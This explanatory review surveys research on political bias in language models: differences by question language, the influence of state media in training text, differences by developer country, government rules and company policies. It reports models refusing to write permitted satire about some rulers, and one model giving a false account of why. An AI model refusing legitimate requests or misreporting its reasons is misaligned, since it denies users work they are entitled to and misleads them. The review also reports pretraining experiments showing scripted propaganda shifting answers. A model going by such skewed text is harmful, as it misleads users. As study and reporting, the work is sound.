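balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance can range from −100, for complete agreement with Ukraine's side, to 100, for complete agreement with Russia's. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian. Answers in some other languages favoured Ukraine even less, including Mandarin Chinese (−42.72) and Sango, a language of the Central African Republic (−27.31). The balance favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, so a Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker would usually get answers that favour the same side, though less strongly in Russian.

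Chupilkin then scored each country by the average balance of its official languages and compared these scores with three measures of the country's attitude to the war. Many countries share a language and therefore a score, so Chupilkin repeated the comparison with those countries merged.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation | Correlation with countries merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 | 0.644 |
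| Failure to support Ukraine in UN votes | 183 | 0.384 | 0.448 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 | −0.724 |

All three correlations are in the direction expected if the answers reflected the politics of the places where people speak each language. Where the public thinks better of Russia, the models' answers in the local languages tend to lean less towards Ukraine. Each correlation had the same sign in every model, and no single pair of statements was responsible for the correlations.

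Still, a balance closer to zero could come from a model's poor grasp of the language rather than from pro-Russian text. Such a model may give less decisive scores to every statement, which would weaken its lean towards Ukraine. This might explain some of the result for Sango, and some of the correlation with UN votes, if countries that abstained more often have official languages with little written text. It is not a plausible explanation for Russian or Mandarin, which have enormous amounts of text. As in the study of neutral points, all the models received the same translations, and Chupilkin checked these only automatically.

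### Where the language made little difference

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They first tested whether each model's answers stayed the same when the wording changed, and analysed only the six models that passed at least half of these tests on average, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

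The models' overall position between left and right did not differ significantly between English and any of the other four languages, although many models differed significantly from one another. Language mattered more on particular issues. The models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The researchers may have missed some other differences because they had as few as 16 statements on some issues, and a lack of significance in a small sample is weak evidence that the answers are the same in two languages.

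A model that gives similar answers in five languages may be applying one set of opinions in all of them, or it may have learned separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues changed models' opinions in one language and checked their answers in the others. They used DPO to train two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. One version of each model learned to prefer left-wing responses to these statements, and another learned to prefer right-wing responses. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have changed.

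The answers shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing version of Llama, on the welfare state. When the models wrote short opinionated texts, the left-wing versions were again further left than the right-wing ones.

If Weeber and colleagues' result holds for ordinary preference tuning, people who rate answers in English could influence what a model tells users in German or Italian. But the raters' views would then be a poor explanation for differences between languages, because feedback that shifts answers equally in every language leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The experiment used 20,000 examples for each version, all political and all favouring the same side. Ordinary preference data contains far less political content, so any effect would probably be smaller. The researchers did not test tuning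 in a language other than English, or whether the shift would carry over to a language such as Arabic or Chinese.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that changing the language made little difference, even with Chinese and Russian. They wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, such as the Opium Wars and the Cuban missile crisis, each with two accounts from the countries involved. Four models had to choose the correct account or say that both were equally correct or both wrong. In English, GPT-4o-mini favoured the American account in at least 76% of cases, whichever other country was involved. They then repeated the test in Russian, French and Chinese, and reported "only marginal differences".

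Their detailed results are less stable than that suggests. The table shows how often each model chose the American account of 14 events involving the United States and China.

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 57% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 43% |
| Average | 52% | 50% |

Two models chose the American account less often in Chinese and the other two chose it more often, so the average hardly changes. Each of the 14 events is worth about seven percentage points, so these are changes of two or three events and could be noise. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that asking in Chinese reliably produces a more Chinese view of history. An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When told in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account of these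 events more than 90% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Amayuelas and colleagues found that most of the influence of language depends on the topic, so a model's answers in another language can be further left than its English answers on one issue and further right on another. An overall score, like the one Weeber and colleagues used for their main comparison, would average out many of these differences. The exception they found on environmental protection is the kind of topic-specific difference one would expect.

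The topic probably matters too. Governments and media in different countries have for years promoted opposing accounts of the war in Ukraine, whereas voting-advice statements mostly concern taxes, welfare and other domestic policies that people argue about in similar terms across Western Europe. Alali and colleagues, who translated only the questions tied to particular regions, counted 30 cases in which a model's stance changed with the language. They suggest that a model relies more on the evidence and framing common in text written in the question's language.

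Answers in some languages also differ from the English ones more than others do. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each prompt. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both the economic and the social scale. English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while answers in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian were often closer to the centre or further right. A study limited to English, German, French, Spanish and Italian would have missed the differences in those four languages.

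But a model can answer differently even in closely related languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares English, Spanish and French, and reports that answers shifted clearly between languages for Mistral Large but not for Qwen-2.5. When the models had to answer as supporters of particular Argentine political movements, Mistral's shifts disappeared, and Qwen's answers shifted between languages under several of these identities. The effect of language also depended heavily on the model in Barmettler's Swiss referendum test. The effect of language on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another model, or even on the same model in a different role.

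In the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, answers in different languages mostly moved closer together as models grew, and nearly all shifted towards the libertarian left. But the number of language pairs with a statistically significant difference generally rose. For the Aya Expanse models, it went from 28 to 53 of 91 possible pairs on the social scale, and from 36 to 44 on the economic scale. Gurgurov and colleagues think that larger models develop more finely differentiated political positions in each language. Alternatively, larger models may respond more consistently to rewordings, which would make small gaps easier to detect. Size could help explain why Weeber and colleagues found so little difference between languages, since they mostly used small models, but it cannot be the whole explanation because some of the largest models still show differences.

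Whether a study finds a difference between languages may depend on how it scores the answers. Chupilkin used a graded scale, on which answers in Russian and Ukrainian were 25 points apart. If the models had been forced to choose a side, they might have picked Ukraine in both languages, hiding the difference. Weeber and colleagues and Salnikov and colleagues used forced choices, which record a shift only when it is large enough to change the answer. Finer scales can also detect small shifts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that language often moved models by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scales of the Political Compass. When the models played supporters of different ideologies, these shifts rarely changed which ideology they appeared to support.

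Scoring can also explain why Amayuelas and colleagues found that language mattered more than the model, while Weeber and colleagues found the opposite. Weeber and colleagues used a questionnaire, which compares every model with the same fixed statements, so a model that is generally further left gets a different score from one that is further right. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model's neutral passages only with its own supportive and critical ones. If all three lean left to the same degree, the lean cancels out, so this method will miss some of the differences between models. Its finding that language matters five times as much as the model applies to where a model places the middle of a debate, not to its overall political position.

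## Why would the language of a question change the answer?

One explanation is that a model learns from different text in each language. The words of a Chinese question have mostly appeared in Chinese text, so the answer depends more on what people have written in Chinese than in English. Anyone who controls much of the text in a language would therefore have some influence over a model's answers in that language, even before preference tuning.

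In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already influence models through their control of the media. They report six studies, five of them on China. A government can shape the text available in a language by publishing a lot of its own and censoring other people's, and China does both. State media also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the programs that collect training data. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, the researchers add that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately used their media to influence models.

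Languages are only partly separate within a model. Earlier research found that models answer factual questions more consistently across languages that share many tokens. English shares few tokens with Chinese but more with German, French, Spanish and Italian, which might help explain why Weeber and colleagues found so little difference between the European languages.

### Official wording in the training data

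China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, scripts some of the articles newspapers print. For the first study, the researchers gathered 530,694 articles they had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that human readers usually concluded that one had copied the other or both had copied a third.

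About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather but reached about 24% for those that named certain leaders or institutions.

The researchers point out that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that ratio compares documents containing copied passages with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12. Most of the documents that matched official articles shared some passages with them but were not reprints. Only 12% came from a known government or news website, so much of the official wording seems to have spread to other parts of the Chinese internet.

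This may be why a count by web address gives a lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state media in another open dataset, and they included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. State media made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, but the share can be far higher in languages with less text online.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
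|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media could therefore have more influence on answers in Uyghur or Belarusian than in Chinese. However, the figures do not separate controlled outlets by the government they serve, and they include Voice of America, which the US government funds. In English, state media never supplied more than about 0.6% of pages, but controlled outlets' share of those pages grew from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share rose sharply at the end of that period as independent outlets blocked web crawlers.

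AI companies rarely disclose their training data in detail, so the second study looked for traces of official text in the models themselves. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each. The models came close to reproducing the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The test was fairly lenient, since a completion counted even if it differed from the original by almost 40% of its characters.

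In the web data, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with about 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were not simply easier to guess. The official wording was therefore probably in the models' training data, although it could have come from any page that repeated it, including a critical one.

### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can memorise a phrase without changing the views it expresses. To test whether official text changes the answers, the researchers further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic, year and length, and a third received other Chinese web pages. The researchers then trained every copy to follow instructions, using the same examples, nearly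 all in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese.

GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy that had received no extra Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. This table paraphrases the answers to one question after 64,000 documents.

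| Text added in pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |

The copies differed less clearly on some questions. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy without extra text already said they were, to a certain extent. The copy trained on unscripted news agreed but listed several faults, while the one trained on general web pages called the elections fair without reservation. The 80% figure shows only how often the answers became more favourable, and some of the changes may have been slight.

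The scripted news had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. The effect was weaker in Japanese, which shares some tokens with the Chinese training text, and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. This would be expected if a model draws mainly, but not only, on text in the language of the question.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of scripted news on a commercial model. The scripted news came last in pretraining, and recent examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. In commercial training, such articles are scattered among trillions of words of other text. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, but they acknowledge that they do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

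### Asking chatbots in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from official text in this way, their answers should favour China's government more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered questions in both languages about political leaders, institutions and systems. The researchers translated each answer into the other language and showed raters each pair in a single language, so that raters could not use the language to tell which answer came from the Chinese question. On average, 75.3% of the nine raters picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China. For questions about other countries, 52.8% picked the answer to the Chinese question, which is about what guessing would produce.

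Newer and larger models showed the difference too. Language models acting as judges rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. American companies built all of these models, so China's rules for AI services can hardly explain the results. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar contrast for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Only two of the model's 1,200 English answers received a propaganda label, but some of its Chinese answers used the same terms as the Chinese government.

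In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues used questions from real people, taking 822 requests from WildChat and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model's answers were again more favourable in Chinese. Judging by the researchers' sample, only about 1.7% of Chinese WildChat conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those they identified were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so an official slant could end up in text that users pass on to other people.

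### Press freedom and the answers in other languages

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so text from the country probably dominates what a model learns in that language. Four models answered questions about each country's politics in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the one in English.

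*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable 75% of the time for the group of countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time for the group with the most. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, whom the Claude models tended to avoid judging.

Because the models in the article were outdated by the time it appeared, Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and published the results on a companion website. Every model's answers were still more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed official phrases at substantially higher rates than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable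 the answers tended to be in the local language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89).

*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the site, describes two changes of method. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge. The researchers also left out questions that a model had refused in either language, whereas the article had included them. This hardly affects the score of GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, and its score might be different if those questions were included.

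### Other explanations

Chinese text might favour China simply because people tend to write favourably about their own country. The pretraining experiment supports this to some extent, since general Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than either those pages or unscripted articles on similar subjects, so national pride is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pride and media control are hard to separate, because censors also shape the general web pages by removing criticism, and some of the people who praise a government mean it.

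National pride would explain the pattern across countries only if people where the press is less free also wrote more favourably about their governments for reasons other than press restrictions. This is possible because press freedom tends to go with wealth and democracy, and a correlation across 37 countries cannot easily separate the three.

The models might also be more positive about everything in some languages, or a translated question might have a different tone. For example, the Chinese word for "autocrat" could be harsher than the English one, making a model more likely to reject it. Waight and colleagues checked for general effects of this kind by asking about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries favoured China somewhat. Results were similar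 when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. A general translation effect therefore seems unlikely, but particular words could still matter.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Companies may do more of it in English, and the balanced or critical answers it teaches may carry over only partly to other languages. When the researchers translated the instruction examples for Llama 2 into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. Having less post-training in Chinese might therefore be one reason commercial models answer differently in Chinese and English, and adding more might reduce the difference.

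The language of a question is also a clue to who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models answer differently when users say they are Republicans, and models might also adjust their answers for someone who writes in Chinese. This effect is hard to distinguish from the influence of training text, as another test by Waight and colleagues shows. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive various vaccines. Where the local schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local one if few people in other countries spoke the language. The researchers take this as a sign that health ministries, like state media, shape the answers through the text they publish. But a model would give the same answers if it used the language to guess where the child lived, which is probably what parents would want it to do.

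The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. Their collection contains only part of the text that the Chinese state influences, and they had no commercial model trained without such text for comparison. The answers about Ukraine that Chupilkin collected in 112 languages fit the same mechanism, but this evidence is also correlational. The evidence is strongest that official text can change a model's answers, which the researchers tested directly. It remains uncertain how much of the difference between ChatGPT's or Claude's answers in different languages comes from such text.

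### Differences that arise without annotators

The Llama 2 experiment matters most for the argument about annotators. The copies of the model differed only in the text that the researchers added during pretraining, and nobody compared or rated answers to train them. All the copies learned from the same instruction examples, a filtered version of Alpaca, although a preference-tuned model had written the answers in those examples. Annotators' preferences therefore cannot explain why one copy called China an autocracy and another called it a democracy.

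Differences can also arise after training, when a chatbot looks things up. Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Articles from one country's media moved the answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English. When the articles came from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers were more consistent between languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia.

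Annotators could still influence the answers in other ways. Waight and colleagues compared each commercial model's answers in two languages, so they would not have detected a shift common to both, like the one in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. But the commercial models had already gone through post-training, and their answers still differed between languages.

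## Do models built in different countries answer differently, and how much of it is by design?

Chinese and American models answer differently, most clearly on questions about China and the United States. On domestic issues such as taxes or schools, the developer's country seems to matter less, and two American models can differ more from each other than one of them does from a Chinese model. Some of these differences match rules that a government or company has written down, while others match no published rule.

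### How models describe politicians

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared how 19 models from eight countries describe 3,991 political figures, without asking the models for their own opinions. They gave each model a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. They did this in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported.

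The clearest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the developer, but differences between models from different regions remained when the researchers averaged over languages. For example, Western models were more favourable than models from Arabic-speaking countries to people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups.

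Some models don't belong clearly to one country, though. The study counts Vikhr Nemo as Russian, but it is a further-trained version of a model from the French company Mistral, and the Saudi model Silma builds on one of Google's. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so if a Chinese and an American model wrote identical paragraphs about Xi Jinping but rated the tone differently, the study would record a difference in how they describe him. A single grader for all 19 models would have avoided this.

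Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok preferred those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the study's publication in npj Artificial Intelligence, this indicates that corporate culture matters as well as national culture. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok more than Gemini, which most people would not guess from the companies' reputations. The models, including Grok 1.5, dated from 2024 or earlier.

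In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues directly asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to rate six leaders on a five-point scale for their handling of the economy, foreign relations, human rights and the environment (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025). All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. All except DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping negatively overall.

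Simple loyalty to the home country doesn't explain these ratings. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, consistently rated Macron above Xi. Among places, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese. DeepSeek therefore stood out mainly relative to the other three models, with which it shared a baseline.

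### Separating the developer from the language

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, varied the prompt language and the developer's country separately. They took 30 issues about China from American news, such as the treatment of Uyghurs, and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, such as gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland. They gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing requests each, half in English and half in Chinese. A typical request was for a letter to the user's boss about one of the issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched human labels best among six candidate graders, labelled each text's stance.

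The table gives the percentage of texts that supported the subject minus the percentage that opposed it, calculated from the study's results.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
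| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In English, all four models were more critical than supportive on the Chinese issues, and the Chinese models were on average 9 points less critical than the American ones. DeepSeek's English texts about China are therefore fairly similar to GPT-4o-mini's, at least on these issues. In Chinese, the gap between the Chinese and American models grew to 24 points.

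On the American issues, switching to Chinese widened the gap between the two groups, as the Chinese models became more negative and the American models slightly more positive. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States, but these totals show that only for the Chinese models. The totals are also hard to interpret as attitudes to the United States, because the American issues include China's growing cooperation with Russia against it, and a text that supports that cooperation counts as positive.

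Averaged over all 60 issues, answers differed slightly more by language than by the developer's country. Country made the larger difference on several American issues, including economic policy and US influence in Latin America. Researchers can change the language of a request and keep everything else the same, but they cannot do that with the country. DeepSeek and OpenAI use different training text, example answers and feedback, so Lim and Röttger describe the differences by origin and make no claim about their causes.

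### An election in Sweden

Both countries in that study have an obvious stake in the questions. Sweden's domestic politics are a useful contrast because none of the leading developers is Swedish. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before the September 2026 parliamentary election. They combined 107 issues, 97 of them from voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks such as opinion pieces and speeches. Each request came in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This produced 148,302 responses, 1,952 of them empty.

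Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 issues, although they come from three countries. Grok agreed least with the others about which proposals to support. The table shows some of the largest gaps, on a scale from −2 (always against the proposal) to +2 (always for it).

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
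| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The wording of the requests may explain part of this gap. A "neutral" request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a supportive answer. That may be why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue when given neutral requests. Grok was the most likely to go along with the request, writing wholly supportive text for at least half the tasks on 50 issues, and this could partly explain its scores on the first four proposals. Its score on the last proposal is better evidence of a conservative lean, because Grok tended to oppose that proposal while the other models supported it.

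According to Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), only Grok stood out significantly. The paper describes two unusual models, Grok and GPT. Grok took different sides from the other models, while GPT took sides less often, giving mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. GPT's scores were on average further from the other models' scores than Grok's were.

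The claim about the middle ground also calls for caution. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though the right-wing Moderates were practically tied with them for Grok. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The parties had to agree or disagree with every proposal, so a model that always wrote balanced texts would be at least one point away from all of them. It would look non-partisan because it took no position, which is different from holding centrist views. The researchers had also not finished checking the automated labels against people's judgements.

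In a less reassuring Danish study, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when people asked whom to vote for, and a candidate test from the 2022 election showed a general political bias. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because a model can write balanced articles about individual proposals and still name a party when someone asks for a recommendation.

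In the United States, a Washington Post test found that the American model GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved similarly. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also American, presented both sides in 93%. Grok, too, leaned left more often than not. This is consistent with the Swedish result, which shows only that Grok was more conservative than the other models on certain issues.

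### Refusing to criticise rulers

Models can also treat countries differently by refusing some requests. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All requests were in English and came from Australia.

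On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 0% | 30% |
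| GPT-5.2 (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (US) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (US) | 0% | 0% |

The developer's country explains little here. Llama and Gemini 3 Pro show about the same gap as the two DeepSeek models, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The exact refusal rates are uncertain, because a separate breakdown for Taiwan in the same report implies different figures for several models, including some refusals by Gemini 3 Flash.

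The Associated Press led its report, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026), with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it said it could not make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

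These explanations are poor evidence of what caused the refusals. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, and Claude's supposed rule did not apply to Trump. The same caution applies to Chang and colleagues, who treated DeepSeek's written reasoning about avoiding "sensitive topics" as a sign of explicit instructions. A model could learn to write such sentences from its training text without anyone instructing it to avoid those topics.

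One possible cause is a general caution about endangering people. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer for a protest in Riyadh could get someone arrested. Concern for safety might produce the same pattern as deference to the Saudi government. Such caution doesn't easily explain why Taiwan, which strongly protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Perhaps models treat anything connected with its dispute with China as sensitive.

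The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and these answers reflected the developer's country more clearly. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's usable responses about China were favourable to the authorities. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 84% for China but only 2% for Turkey. The Board ran both models on a cloud service based mainly in the United States, with the service's optional content filters switched off, so the favourable answers probably came from the models themselves rather than from a filter in DeepSeek's own app.

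### What governments require

Chinese law sets explicit political limits on what generative AI services can produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

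A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, describes how developers can check that they comply. Developers should sample each source of training text before using it, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They also need at least 500 test questions that the finished model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

The standard also limits refusals. Developers need another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail, so the rules push developers towards models that discuss China's system in acceptable terms. This fits DeepSeek's favourable answers better than a simple ban on discussing politics would. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took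 effect in November 2025.

The United States has no equivalent law on what a chatbot may tell the public. The July 2025 order against "woke" AI covers only models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to avoid, and includes no example from the right.

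In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that turned these principles into contract terms. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. They must ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training and its acceptable-use policy, and for a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance made it clearer that companies could comply mostly through disclosure, and it does not set a passing score on any particular test of political bias.

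Pressure on consumer products has grown since then. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert thinks that concern is speculative but that the refusals the Oversight Board measured are a real problem. The proposal concerns answers to factual questions, so it may have little bearing on a model that declines to write a flyer.

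### What companies aim for

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all described how their models should handle politics, but they emphasise different things.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default. The bias evaluation described earlier, which it published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias, partly because people rarely ask about politics. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

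In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave like a professional who deals with the public. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms where it can and keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses can change these defaults, for instance to have Claude give one-sided arguments for debate practice. Anthropic published its test of even-handedness in November 2025.

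xAI presents Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to models that Elon Musk considers "woke", and its usage policy says that it aims to "maximize" users' control, as the Oversight Board notes. In July 2025, a published version of Grok's system prompt told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, points out that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views, according to Chalmers University of Technology.

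Grok also seems to have changed more than its competitors. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the quizzes. Claude's refusals are consistent with Anthropic's wish for it to keep its opinions to itself, but a quiz cannot detect the leaning of a model that refuses to answer it.

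### How a matched pair works

Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Here is an invented pair, with invented results:

| | Essay for admitting more immigrants | Essay for admitting fewer immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 words | 590 words |
| Main arguments | Four | Four |
| Arguments with evidence | Four | Two |
| Caveats | None | Opens by warning that many economists disagree |

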